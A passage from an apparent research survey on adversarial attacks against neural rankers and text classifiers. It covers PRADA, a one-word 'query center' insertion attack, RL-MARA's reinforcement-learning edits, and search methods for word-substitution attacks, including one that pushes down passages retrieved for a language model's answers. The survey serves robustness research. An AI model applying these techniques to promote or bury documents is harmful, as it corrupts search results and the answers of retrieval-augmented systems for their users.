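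### Better gradients and longer climbs

If gradients matter, more accurate ones should improve the attack. In the 2023 journal version, Wu and colleagues gave PRADA the target ranker's own gradients instead of the surrogate's. The success rate barely changed on documents, from 96.7% to 96.8%, but rose from 91.4% to 94.4% on passages. PRADA also kept more swaps, with the share of changed words rising from 4.0% to 4.4% on documents and from 7.8% to 10.2% on passages. This suggests that with better gradients, more of the proposed swaps pass the rank check.

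The PRADA paper also used the BERT surrogate to attack two older neural rankers with different designs, Conv-KNRM and Duet. The success rates on documents were 96.1% for Conv-KNRM and 95.7% for Duet. The paper attributes this partly to transfer between models and partly to the calls to the target ranker during replacement. It didn't test a version with random shifts on these rankers, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

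A rerun of PRADA on MS MARCO passages in *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (2023) adds the measures that the original experiments lack. It covers 1,000 search queries, five passages each from ranks 51 to 100, and three surrogates of different quality:

| Overlap of the surrogate's top ten with the target's | Success rate | Top-10 rate | Mean rank gain |
|---|---|---|---|
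| 73.1% | 77.9% | 3.52% | 23.2 |
| 41.0% | 69.6% | 1.36% | 17.4 |
| 27.3% | 71.5% | 1.86% | 19.1 |

From the first surrogate to the second, the success rate fell by about a tenth, the mean gain by a quarter and the top-10 rate by more than half. Surrogate quality seems to affect how far a passage climbs more than whether it climbs. The third surrogate did slightly better than the second despite its smaller overlap, but it is closer to the target by another measure of agreement. If the same holds for the original experiments, the ablation understates what the gradients contribute, because it measures only whether a document rose.

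The rerun also shows that a success rate is a poor measure of how an attack changes the results a user sees. Starting from the bottom of a list of 1,000, PRADA raised 68.0% of passages, by 65 places on average, but got only one passage out of 5,000 into the top ten. The same problem affects much stronger attacks. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* proposes inserting a sentence written by a language model. Two wordings of the prompt gave success rates of 99.3% and 98.3% for passages that started at ranks 51 to 100, but one put 77.9% of them in the top ten and the other 60.9%. Even the top-10 rate doesn't measure whether the page as a whole became less useful, which depends on what the promoted document displaced.

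### A missing experiment

In the 2022 tests on a BERT ranker, the step with the strongest evidence of producing rank gains is choosing influential words. Trial and error probably matters more, but it was never tested on its own. The gradient-shifted vectors add little to the success rate, but perhaps a good deal to how far a text climbs. The contribution of each step could differ on another ranker. When Karmakar and colleagues reran PRADA in 2026 with full access to the rankers, it raised about 97% of passages on a BERT ranker but only 60% to 70% on monoT5, which uses a different language model.

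The ablation has no variant that keeps the rank check but chooses both words and synonyms without gradients. Such an attack could pick words at random, take any synonym from the list and keep whatever improved the rank. It would need no surrogate, and so none of the thousands of model calls used to train one. Without this attack's success rate and mean rank gain, we can't tell whether the surrogate improves the results enough to justify those calls.

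## Changing one word: short lists of positions tried in turn

Two years before PRADA, *One word at a time* (Raval and Verma, 2020) searched for edits by trial and error, without gradients or a surrogate. The goal was to push relevant documents down the list, and changing one word was often enough. Later attacks that tried to move a document up by changing one word needed more information about the ranker but far fewer trials.

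### Fifty thousand trials for one word

Raval and Verma's attack is score-based. With a limit of one, three or five changed words, it looks for the edit that lowers the ranker's score the most. Each candidate edit lists the positions to change and how much to alter the word at each.

They used differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidates and builds new ones by combining the old:

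new = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃),

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are candidates picked at random and F is a number between 0 and 2. If those three change positions 12, 30 and 18, and F is 0.5, the new candidate changes position 12 + 0.5 × (30 − 18) = 18. The ranker scores the new candidates, and the best of the old and new survive to the next round.

With a population of 500 and 100 rounds, each attack scores up to about 50,000 documents. In a 58-word passage, that would be enough to try more than 800 replacements at every position. The results therefore show roughly how much damage one word can do when there is almost no limit on trials.

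Raval and Verma attacked three neural rankers that predate BERT rerankers (DRMM, Duet and KNRM), using 220 search queries from MS MARCO and 240 from WikiQA, a question-answering collection. Each query had a ranked list of 50 documents, and they attacked the relevant ones in the top five. Changing one word lowered every attacked document by at least one place on all three rankers. But replacing a random word with its nearest neighbour also lowered 50% to 67% of them, so a fall of one place is easy to achieve.

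The difference is much clearer for falls of at least five places. On MS MARCO, the search caused such a fall for 89% of documents with KNRM, 87% with Duet and 11% with DRMM, while random replacement did so for at most 1%.

Changing one word had about half the effect of changing five on two of the rankers, KNRM and Duet. On KNRM, one changed word put a relevant MS MARCO passage below 11.5 irrelevant ones on average, and five put it below 21.4. The averages for Duet were 8.1 and 14.6. On DRMM they were 0.9 and 6.8, so one word had much less than half the effect of five.

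The rankers also differed in which words mattered. On MS MARCO, the search changed a query word in 65% of documents for DRMM and 2% for KNRM. When Raval and Verma penalised changes to query words, the average number of irrelevant passages overtaking the document fell from 0.94 to 0.40 on DRMM, but only from 11.5 to 11.1 on KNRM.

These results on lowering relevant documents don't directly apply to raising irrelevant ones, because the attacker then has to create a match instead of breaking one already in the text. Raval and Verma remark that irrelevant documents are easy to perturb by adding noisy text, but they don't report results for them.

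### Searching the whole vocabulary with gradients

In *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022), Wang, Lyu and Anand added or replaced a few tokens in documents to make BERT rankers rank them higher or lower. White-box access let them use gradients to search the whole vocabulary for promising tokens. They combined this with beam search, which keeps several partly finished edits at each step instead of only the best one.

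Wang and colleagues found that BERT rankers are especially sensitive to edits at the start of a document. They also found a small set of tokens that worked as adversarial edits for many queries. An attacker could try these tokens on a new document without searching for new ones.

### The query center

Karmakar and colleagues choose the new word before they look at the document, so their attack only has to search for a position. They call this word the query center. For a search query with words q₁ to qₖ and word vectors v(q₁) to v(qₖ), they compute the mean

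v(q) = (v(q₁) + … + v(qₖ)) / k

and take the vocabulary word whose vector has the highest cosine with it. The vectors are the counter-fitted ones that PRADA uses to find synonyms.

Suppose the query is "heart disease", with "heart" at (1, 0) and "disease" at (0, 1). The mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each query word has a cosine of 0.71 with it. If the vocabulary also contains "cardiac" at (0.9, 0.5), its cosine with the mean is 0.96, so "cardiac" is the query center although it isn't in the query.

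Real vocabularies may not have such a word. If the k query words have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√k with the mean, or 0.5 for four words. When no other word has a higher cosine, the query center is one of the query words, and inserting it is keyword stuffing with a single keyword. Karmakar and colleagues don't report how often this happens. They also don't mention filtering out words like "what" and "is", which count as much in the mean as words about the topic.

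### Three ways to place it

The simplest rule puts the query center at the start of the document. Karmakar and colleagues chose this position because of Wang and colleagues' finding.

A second rule replaces the document word most similar to the query center, skipping the query center itself if it is already in the document. This keeps the length the same and probably disturbs the text least, but it removes the word that already matched the search query most closely. In a passage that mentions "heart", for example, the attack might swap it for "cardiac" and gain very little.

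The third rule uses gradients to choose which positions to try. The attacker computes PRADA's importance score for every token, inserts the query center at each of the 20 highest-scoring positions in turn, and keeps the version that the ranker scores highest. This takes one gradient computation and 20 scored trials per document. The attacker needs white-box access to compute the gradient but only the ranker's scores to run the trials.

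The gradient isn't an obvious guide to where to insert a word, because it measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in an existing token. An insertion leaves that token unchanged and shifts every later token by one position. The 20 trials can correct for this if the shortlist includes at least one good position.

For passages, the shortlist doesn't save much either. A passage of 58 words has only 59 places to insert another word. An attacker could try them all with about three times as many trials and no gradient, which would make the attack score-based. The shortlist would save more on long documents, but Karmakar and colleagues tested only passages.

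### Results beside PRADA

Karmakar and colleagues used search queries from the TREC Deep Learning track, a yearly evaluation of search systems, with 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020. For each query, they reranked BM25's top 100 passages with a BERT ranker and with monoT5, a reranker built on the T5 language model. They gave PRADA the same white-box access as their own attack. Each cell shows the success rate, then the mean rank gain:

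| Attack | BERT, 2019 | BERT, 2020 | monoT5, 2019 | monoT5, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, white-box | 96.69%, 17.84 | 97.74%, 20.10 | 69.78%, 11.61 | 59.62%, 7.42 |
| Query center, best of 20 positions | 90.97%, 12.97 | 87.10%, 9.47 | 65.18%, 11.78 | 59.49%, 7.95 |
| Query center at the start | 56.64%, 8.20 | 44.18%, 4.20 | 57.48%, 9.21 | 50.23%, 5.57 |
| Query center replaces most similar word | 38.09%, 4.59 | 30.90%, 2.06 | 53.78%, 7.45 | 45.53%, 4.34 |

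Karmakar and colleagues call the gains of their best attack comparable to PRADA's. That is fair for monoT5, where the gains differ by about half a position or less. With so few search queries and no significance tests, we can't tell from those differences which attack is better. On BERT, though, the one-word attack gained 73% as many positions as PRADA in 2019 and only 47% as many in 2020.

Trying 20 positions instead of inserting the word at the start raised the success rate on BERT by 34 points in 2019 and 43 in 2020, but on monoT5 by only 8 and 9 points. On monoT5 in 2019, the query center failed at all 20 positions for more than a third of the passages, whereas 20 independent tries with a 57% chance of success each would almost never all fail. Another word might have worked on some of these passages, but the attack tries only the query center.

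The averages seem to include failed edits as zeros. Adding one word to a 58-word passage changes about 1.7% of it, wherever the word goes. But the reported share of changed words on BERT in 2019 was 1.49% for the best of 20 positions and 0.98% for the start, close to 1.7% multiplied by each success rate. If the mean gains also include failed edits as zeros, they leave out any drops in rank those edits caused. An attacker who inserts the word at the start without checking the result should then expect a smaller mean gain than the 8.20 in the table.

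Under that convention, dividing the mean gain by the success rate gives the average climb of the passages that rose. On BERT in 2019, this was 14.3 positions when the attack used the best of 20 places in the passage and 14.5 when it used the start. In 2020, the figures were 10.9 and 9.5. Searching over places mainly increased the number of passages that rose. It may also have lengthened some climbs, because the extra passages were probably harder to move.

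### Is one word a fair match for PRADA?

The main argument for the one-word attack is that it changes so little. PRADA changed 12.3% of the words on BERT in 2019, or about seven in an average passage. But PRADA's first accepted swap already raises the passage, so if the rerun kept PRADA's rank check, PRADA could have stopped there with the same 96.69% success rate. Karmakar and colleagues don't report the mean gain after the first swap.

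The rerun also edits more heavily than the original attack. Using a surrogate, Wu and colleagues changed 7.8% of the words in MS MARCO passages. The edited passages had a similarity of 0.932 to the originals, compared with 0.87 and 0.85 on BERT in the rerun. Karmakar and colleagues don't list their settings for PRADA, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

The 3.55% of words that PRADA reportedly changed when attacking monoT5 in 2020 looks wrong. The 2019 figure was 9.70%, yet similarity was slightly lower in 2020 (0.88 against 0.89). It would be odd for about a third as many changes to reduce similarity more, so the 3.55% is a poor basis for comparing edit sizes.

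The one-word attack changes fewer words than PRADA but probably needs a similar number of trials. With Wu and colleagues' settings for passages, PRADA makes up to 20 rank checks, plus a few gradient computations.

The two attacks try quite different words in those 20 trials. PRADA can only replace a word with one of its listed synonyms, while the query center can introduce a topic that the passage never mentions. For example, the one-word attack can add "cardiac" to a passage about healthy diets that doesn't mention hearts. PRADA could do so only if the passage already contained a word with "cardiac" among its synonyms. The one-word attack therefore has a stronger word to use, but PRADA tries a different replacement at each position, so one poor choice doesn't spoil all 20 trials.

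Either difference could affect the results, so the table can't show which search is better. One could separate the effect of the search from that of the word choice by letting PRADA use the query center as a candidate, or by limiting the one-word attack to synonyms. Inserting the query center at 20 random positions would show what the gradient adds. Karmakar and colleagues ran none of these tests. Their substitution rule is the closest to PRADA's constraints, since it swaps an existing word for a similar one, but it makes only one attempt and has no stated minimum similarity.

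An extra word in the middle of a sentence may look odder than a synonym, even if it barely changes the sentence-encoder vector. Karmakar and colleagues call their one-word edits semantically plausible, but their only evidence is similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98. They had no human judges and didn't run a spam detector.

### Why the middle of the list moves most

The one-word attack succeeds most often on passages ranked about 40 to 80, which Karmakar and colleagues call a "Goldilocks zone". They suggest that passages near the top already score close to the maximum, while those at the bottom are too far off topic for one word to help. Most of PRADA's failures on longer documents were also near the top or bottom of the ranking.

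The spacing of the scores could also explain it. If competitors in the middle of the list have nearly equal scores, a small increase takes a passage past several of them, while the same increase near either end might not take it past even one. Score gains for each range of ranks would help tell these explanations apart. If the gains were about the same everywhere, spacing would be the more likely cause. Karmakar and colleagues report only the average over all ranks.

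A passage that climbs 13 places from the middle of the list is still well outside the top ten, so few users would see it. Karmakar and colleagues argue that such moves can matter when a search system has further stages that keep only part of the list. If the next stage takes the top 50, for example, a passage that rises from rank 60 to 47 reaches that stage.

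## Greedy search and its alternatives: evidence from attacks on text classifiers

PRADA tries its swaps in order of importance and keeps each one only if the rank improves. Earlier attacks on text classifiers searched in much the same way, and researchers have compared search methods more carefully for classifiers than for rankers. A text classifier assigns a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, usually with a probability. An attack succeeds when small edits change the label.

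All the controlled comparisons in this section come from attacks on classifiers. A ranker that reveals only ranks gives an attacker much less information, and some methods that do well on classifiers get stuck when used against such a ranker.

### One word at a time, most important first

TextFooler, the classifier attack by Jin and colleagues, scores each word's importance by deleting it, then goes through the words from most to least important and tests every allowed synonym of each. If any synonym changes the label, the attack picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it finds the synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label, keeps it if that probability is lower than for the current text, and moves on to the next word.

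For a text of W words with up to T candidates each, this takes W calls to score the words and at most W × T to test the candidates, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text. Jin and colleagues counted 166 calls against BERT for film reviews of 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of 885 words, or five to eight calls per word. PRADA, which relies on a surrogate, makes at most 50 calls per document.

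*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps nearly the same search but changes where the replacements come from. It scores each word's importance by masking it instead of deleting it. It then uses BERT as a language model to predict which words fit at each position, and a single pass gives candidates for the whole text. The original word stays visible during this pass because, if "cat" were hidden in a sentence about liking a cat, "dog" would fit just as well. Antonyms often fit too, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters them out with a dictionary.

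On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack needed 273 calls to the classifier on average, and TextFooler needed 743. BERT-Attack also changed fewer words (4.1% against 12.8%) and left the classifier slightly less accurate. These results provide little evidence about how to search, because both attacks search greedily by word importance. Most of the difference in calls probably comes from the candidate words. BERT's suggestions need not be synonyms, so BERT-Attack has more candidates to choose from and tends to change the label sooner.

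### Keeping several versions of the text

TextFooler ranks the words once, on the original text, and keeps that order. Plain greedy search instead tests every candidate at every position in each round, makes the single best change, and starts again from the changed text. For a text of W words with T candidates per word, one round takes up to W × T calls to the classifier. There can be W rounds, so the total number of calls grows with W² × T.

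In each round, beam search tests every single-word change to each of the b best texts from the previous round and keeps the b best results. With b = 1, this is greedy search. A larger b can retain a change that isn't the best on its own but works well in combination with another, though it multiplies the number of model calls by about b.

*BeamAttack* (2023) criticises greedy search for ending in local optima, texts that no single change improves although a combination of changes would. Its version of beam search goes through the words one by one and selects from both the previous round's texts and the new ones, so a text can stay in the beam without being changed again.

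Genetic search creates new texts by combining earlier ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) starts with 60 copies of the text and replaces one random word in each, using whichever of up to four candidates helps the attack most. It then picks pairs of texts as parents, favouring those closest to changing the label. Each child takes every word from one parent or the other at random, and then gets one more replacement. This continues for up to 20 generations. With p texts, g generations and T candidates, the number of calls to the classifier grows with g × p × T, regardless of the text's length.

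The genetic attack changed the classifier's label for 97% of film reviews, compared with 52% for a greedy baseline. But this baseline chose words at random, so the experiment didn't test a greedy search that changes words in order of importance.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) added word ranking and a new replacement rule to genetic search. It reports that on IMDB film reviews, calls to the classifier fell from 6,493 to 212 and accuracy after the attack fell from 45.7% to 13.6%. The figures for the original genetic attack match those in Li and colleagues' table, where the IMDB result covers only 50 reviews. A drop in calls this large is hard to explain without the ranking, but we can't tell how much of it the ranking produced, because the new replacement rule also changes which words the search can use.

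### Yoo and colleagues' comparison

In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues ran the comparison that these papers lacked. They gave every search algorithm the same candidate words and similarity limits, then compared success rates and the number of calls to the target model. The targets were BERT-base and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, both small by today's standards.

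The table shows their results for BERT on Yelp, with candidates from the counter-fitted vectors that PRADA also uses. The numbers of calls are averages over successful attacks. The last row is particle swarm optimisation, which is similar to genetic search but also crosses each text with its own best earlier version and with the best text found so far.

| Search | Calls grow with | Success rate | Calls | Words changed |
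|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | W × T | 29.9% | 61 | 8.2% |
| Importance order, by gradient | W × T | 33.2% | 55 | 6.2% |
| Importance order, by deletion | W × T | 33.7% | 189 | 6.9% |
| Plain greedy | W² × T | 39.5% | 810 | 3.4% |
| Beam, 8 texts | b × W² × T | 42.7% | 5,546 | 3.2% |
| Genetic | g × p × T | 37.6% | 5,098 | 5.1% |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 47.2% | 20,279 | 6.6% |

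Plain greedy search raised the success rate by about six percentage points over importance order but needed four times as many calls. Beam search added another three points but needed almost seven times as many calls as greedy search. The genetic attack did worse than plain greedy search in this comparison, and it beat the eight-text beam search in only one of the 15 combinations of model, data and candidates.

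The choice of candidate replacement words affected the success rate much more than any change of search algorithm in the table. When the attack changed words in order of importance, measured by deleting each one, using looser candidates from HowNet, a database of word meanings, raised its success rate on the same reviews from 33.7% to 91.9%.

How much ordering the words helped also depended on the source of candidate substitutes. Compared with random order, deletion scores raised the success rate by 20 points with HowNet, four with the counter-fitted vectors and less than half a point with WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. Gradients were no better than deletion in most cases. These results fit the PRADA ablation, in which random positions still gave a high success rate, though Wu and colleagues tested only one source of synonyms.

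Yoo and colleagues also limited the number of calls to the classifier. On Yelp and on short film reviews, searches that changed words in order of importance did best under low limits, but plain greedy and beam search overtook them at higher ones. Under the lowest limits, choosing words in random order beat ranking them by deletion score, because the ranking uses one call per word before any edit is made.

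They recommend importance order for long texts, and documents in a ranking are usually longer than the reviews they tested. A 500-word document is more than three times as long as an average Yelp review, so by the formula beam search would need about eleven times as many calls, or around 60,000 instead of the 5,546 in the table.

### Finding influential words by segments

Deleting words one by one wastes calls to the classifier if most of them don't matter. An attacker can instead remove half the text, see how far the probability falls, do the same for the other half, and continue inside the half that mattered more. For a 200-word text, this reaches a single word after about eight splits, or 16 calls, while deleting each word in turn takes 200 calls.

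Binary splitting uses those 16 calls to find only one word. In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025), the greedy baseline changed about 7% of the words in IMDB reviews averaging 215 words, or about 15 words per review. Fifteen separate searches of 16 calls each would take 240 calls, more than scoring every word once. Binary splitting can also miss an influential word in the half that looks less important.

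Belde and colleagues therefore combined the two approaches. Their method splits the text into N parts, splits again within the part whose removal hurts classification most, and switches to deleting single words once the part is shorter than 10% of the text. With N = 3 and 200 words, the parts shrink from about 67 words to 22 and then to 7. The splits take nine calls and the word deletions about seven. Another version starts with whole sentences, so that the first cuts don't break them up.

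The attacks covered 1,000 texts from each of four datasets and all used the same WordNet replacements. These are the average calls per successful attack on two classifiers, DistilBERT (a smaller BERT) and Llama 3. AG News contains news items of about 43 words.

| Word selection | DistilBERT, IMDB | Llama 3, IMDB | DistilBERT, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 425 | 430 | 153 |
| Binary splitting | 484 | 547 | 153 |
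| Hybrid, N = 3 | 392 | 427 | 138 |
| Hybrid, sentences first, N = 3 | 362 | 454 | 164 |

Success rates in each column stayed within three points of each other. The abstract gives a saving of up to 25.82%, apparently relative to binary splitting, since its example is the drop from 484 calls to 362. The drop from the word-by-word baseline is 15%, from 425 calls to 362. On Llama 3, the sentence version needed more calls than the baseline, as it did on the short news items.

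These experiments don't cover a side effect of deleting text when the target is a ranker. If a document is longer than the 512-token cutoff, deleting a paragraph near the start brings text from beyond the cutoff into the ranker's input. The change in score then reflects both the deleted paragraph and the added text. Overwriting the paragraph with neutral words would avoid most of this.

### Word choice as a bandit problem

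Some classifiers return only a label, without a probability, so most single edits don't visibly change the output. The same is true of a ranker that shows only positions. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed for such classifiers. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the label from changing, called a pivot set, and then replaces those words.

To test a candidate set of words, the attack keeps those words, blanks out others at random, and checks whether the label stays the same. The share of random variants that keep the label is the set's retention precision. The attack starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever word gives the highest precision, until the precision reaches 0.85 or the search has used 80% of the calls. In one film review, "great" alone did not reach 0.85, but "great" and "character" together did.

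Testing every candidate set equally often would waste calls on hopeless ones. Dividing a limited number of trials among options with unknown rewards is called a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines. PivotAttack keeps a confidence interval for each set and uses its next calls on the sets whose intervals leave the most important comparison unsettled.

The bandit algorithm guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's precision is within ε of the best set's. Liang and colleagues set ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the chosen set is guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best only at least 15% of the time. Since precision runs from 0 to 1, this gives almost no assurance, and any case for the method has to rest on the experiments.

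With 100 calls per text, PivotAttack changed BERT's label on 47.5% of short film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the best of seven rival attacks. On Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, it tied with the best rival at 9.7% but changed half as many words. On Amazon reviews it came second. Against Qwen2.5, a language model fine-tuned for the task, it changed the label on 3.9% of Yelp reviews, compared with 3.7% for the best rival.

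Liang and colleagues also replaced the pivot set with random words. Against an LSTM, the attack's success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on the film reviews. The bandit search helps, but the attack gets most of its successes without it.

In tests with budgets from 50 to 500 calls on two sets of short reviews, PivotAttack reportedly stayed ahead, and its lead tended to grow with the budget. A separate ablation fits this pattern less well. With 300 calls, the full method scored 15.2% on Yelp and 49.8% on the film reviews, slightly less than the LSTM results with 100 calls. The paper doesn't name the ablation's target model, which may explain the difference.

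The low success on Yelp is the more relevant result for document ranking. The attack reserves 80 of its 100 calls for the bandit search, which leaves 20, or less than one per word of an average review. In a long web document, those 20 calls would have to cover several times as many words.

### When the feedback is a rank

An attack on a classifier tries to change its decision, so it targets the words that support that decision. An attacker who wants to promote a document often needs to keep the words that support its ranking. If deleting "cardiac" lowers a document's score for a search about heart disease, replacing it will probably lower the score too. Choosing words by deletion scores or pivot sets would select words like this, so both methods suit demoting documents better than promoting them.

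An attacker who sees only ranks also cannot detect partial progress. Suppose the target document scores 4.10 and the document ranked just above it scores 4.45. Two synonym substitutions, at different positions, would each add 0.20. Either one alone would raise the score to 4.30 without changing the rank, so a greedy search rejects both. Together they would raise it to 4.50 and move the target up one place. An attacker who sees scores would keep the first synonym and then add the second.

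This may be why greedy search does better on classifiers than its simplicity would suggest. Yoo and colleagues think attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, which means that an edit usually helps less when the text already contains more edits. Greedy search suits such problems because an edit that will be useful later already looks useful now. Ranks break this pattern, as in the example, where either synonym alone gains nothing but adding the second gains a full position.

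*GraphRAG-LTM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rank-only greedy search that can stall in this way. The attack targets systems that retrieve passages for a language model, and it edits the search query instead of a document to push relevant passages down. It accepts a synonym only if the change lowers a loss computed from the ranks, and it stops when no allowed synonym does so. The loss adds up the positions of several passages, so it probably changes more often than the rank of a single document would.

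When Llama 3 generated the answers, the average answer score fell from 30.8 to 19.8 when the attack used rank feedback and to 14.7 when it used gradients. The gradient version could also choose from the whole vocabulary instead of a list of synonyms, so the difference between the two results doesn't show how much the gradients alone helped.

To compare the ways out of a stall, suppose the example has 50 positions and one proposed synonym for each, as in PRADA. Two synonyms add 0.20 each and the other 48 have no effect. In this version, no single swap changes the rank.

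| Search, using ranks only | Calls | Does it find the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, keeping only improvements | 50 | Never |
| Greedy, also keeping ties | At most 50 | Always, along with useless swaps |
| Beam, 8 texts, two rounds | 442 | About 30% of the time |
| All pairs | At most 1,225 | Always |
| All 50 swaps at once, then undoing them one by one | 51 | Always |

Beam search can escape because it keeps its best texts even when none of them has improved. But the first round produces 50 tied texts, and the search keeps an arbitrary eight. The chance that these include at least one of the two useful swaps is 1 − (42 × 41)/(50 × 49), or 30%. If they do, the second round finds the pair. Otherwise, each further round takes nearly 400 more calls.

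Genetic search can also escape, since a child may inherit one useful synonym from each parent. But while every text has the same rank, the search cannot favor the parents that carry those synonyms. A full run with Alzantot and colleagues' settings also takes around 5,000 calls. Segment splitting doesn't help, because it only changes which positions the attacker tries first. Testing all pairs works here, but if the document needed three synonyms to move, there would be 19,600 combinations to test.

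Keeping ties solves the problem in this example with no downside. In a real document, however, some tied swaps would lower the score, but not by enough to lose a place. The attacker would keep those too, using up the edit budget and perhaps falling further below the score of the document ranked one place higher.

The last method in the table comes from attacks on classifiers that return only a label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) first replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words as long as the new label holds. A ranking attack could swap many words at once until the document's rank improves, then undo the unnecessary swaps.

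The first step's success rate on a ranker would depend on how many of the swaps do harm. Wu and colleagues' simple baselines give a rough idea of this rate. They replaced 50 words at once with near neighbours, which raised the rank of between 8% and 44% of documents, depending on the words replaced. An attacker could repeat the first step with other synonyms until it succeeded, using one call per try.

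An attacker can also get around the stall by using a surrogate ranker, which provides scores. Beam search on the surrogate takes computing time but no calls to the target, and the attacker can submit only the finished document for a rank check. RL-MARA, which learns the order of its edits, also gets its training feedback from a surrogate. But a thorough search may find edits that exploit the surrogate's mistakes and have no effect on the target.

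## RL-MARA: learning where to edit and in what order

PRADA and the one-word attack edit only single words. In RL-MARA, Liu and colleagues combine edits of three sizes in the same document: single words, phrases of two to five words, and sentences of six to ten words. Two neural networks learn to choose the edits through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned high rewards.

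### Three sizes of edit

Liu and colleagues give two reasons for mixing edits of different sizes. Documents match search queries in different ways, so a ranker may be sensitive to one word in one document and to a whole sentence in another. A single document may also have several weak points of different sizes. They excluded single-character edits because these tend to produce ungrammatical text and are easy to defend against, and whole-paragraph edits because these could arouse suspicion.

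Mixing word, phrase and sentence edits makes the search much larger. A 500-word document has 500 single words to edit, plus 1,990 runs of two to five words and 2,465 runs of six to ten. Together these make nearly ten times as many places to edit as the single words alone, although many of the runs aren't real phrases or sentences. Each place also has more possible replacements, since a language model can write thousands of versions of a phrase, while a synonym list offers a handful of words.

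The edits also share one edit budget. With 25 words to change, an attacker can swap 25 single words, or replace two ten-word sentences and one five-word phrase. An attack that always took the edit with the largest gain would tend to use its budget on sentences, even if several small edits would have gained more in total.

### Earlier reinforcement learning, for groups of search queries

Liu and colleagues had already used reinforcement learning in their 2023 topic-oriented attack, which edits one document to raise its ranking for a group of related search queries. One version generates five words, one at a time, and inserts them at the start of the document. The other replaces 50 words with synonyms and learns which word to replace next.

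To choose a word, the second version computes PRADA's importance scores on the surrogate for each search query in the group and adds them up. A small neural network turns these sums into a probability for each word. The attack replaces the word with the highest probability, recomputes the scores on the edited document, and repeats.

The reward depends on an anchor document for each search query, ranked one, five or ten places above the target document. The anchors move further up the ranking as the attack succeeds. If the edited document scores below its anchor for even one query, the attack receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise, the reward is the document's largest margin over an anchor across all queries in the group, plus a term for naturalness.

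The experiments used 2,000 MS MARCO documents with average ranks of 95 to 100, and groups of 20 queries. The learned word replacements raised 40.1% of the documents in the rankings for all 20 queries. PRADA, with its importance scores averaged over the group, did so for 15.3%. With a limit of ten replacements, the learned version still gained 11.1 positions on average, compared with 8.2 for PRADA with 30.

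This suggests that choosing words in a better order can make up for a smaller edit budget. But the learned version also recomputes gradients after every replacement, while PRADA computes them once, so learning may not explain all of the difference. The edited document reached the top ten in only 1.5% of rankings.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a search engine that responds to attacks. At each of four updates, they trained the target ranker to treat documents that had risen more than 20 places as irrelevant, and let the attacks adapt. The share of documents that rose for all queries fell to 12.8% for the learned attack and 6.2% for PRADA. The learned attack was still about twice as successful as PRADA, but it had lost a larger share of its original success.

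For future work, they proposed letting the attack choose among character, word and sentence edits. RL-MARA makes this kind of choice, but for a single search query.

### The reward

Liu and colleagues model the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices. The state is the document's current text, and an action is one edit, which produces the next state. A run ends when the next edit would exceed the limit of 25 changed words.

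After each edit, the surrogate scores the new text, and the reward is

−1, if the surrogate's score fell,

(gain ÷ words changed) + 0.2 × naturalness, otherwise.

The gain is the rise in the surrogate's score since the previous edit. To measure naturalness, the attack gives ChatGPT the original and edited documents and asks for a short explanation and two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how similar the documents are and one for how fluent the edited document is. Naturalness is the sum of the two ratings.

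Take a one-word edit that raises the score by 0.3, with a naturalness of 1.7. Its reward is

0.3 ÷ 1 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.3 + 0.34 = 0.64.

An eight-word edit with the same naturalness that raises the score by 1.2 earns

1.2 ÷ 8 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 0.15 + 0.34 = 0.49.

The longer edit raises the score four times as much but gets a smaller reward, because its gain per word is half as large. Favoring the shorter edit makes sense when the edit budget is fixed. If later edits worked as well as the first, 25 one-word edits would raise the score by 7.5, while three eight-word edits would raise it by 3.6.

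The naturalness term also favours short edits in a second way, which is harder to justify. The formula doesn't divide this term by the number of words, so each edit that avoids the penalty earns up to 0.4 from it, regardless of length. Suppose an attack can change eight words and raise the score by 2.4 with either one eight-word edit or eight one-word edits that add 0.3 each. If naturalness is 1.7 throughout, every edit earns 0.64, so the short edits earn 5.12 in total and the long edit earns only 0.64. RL-MARA reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying by 0.9 for each step, but the short edits still earn 3.28, compared with 0.58 for the long one.

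The influence of naturalness also depends on the scale of the surrogate's scores, which isn't reported. If they are probabilities, all the edits to a document can together raise the score by at most 1, and the 0.34 for naturalness at every step would outweigh nearly everything else. If the scores range over ten or twenty points, a fall of 0.1 in ChatGPT's similarity rating, which lowers the reward by 0.02, would hardly affect the choice of edits.

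### Labelling every position

The first network, which Liu and colleagues call the sub-agent, decides which parts of the document to edit and how large each edit should be. The surrogate first computes a gradient for every word, as in PRADA. The sub-agent, a BERT model, receives the full gradients rather than only their squared lengths, so it can also use their direction.

For each position, the sub-agent gives a confidence score to each of four labels (word edit, phrase edit, sentence edit and no edit) and chooses the label with the highest score. In "The clinic opened in 1998 and treats patients from three counties", for example, it might label "opened" as a word edit, "from three counties" as a phrase edit and the rest as no edit.

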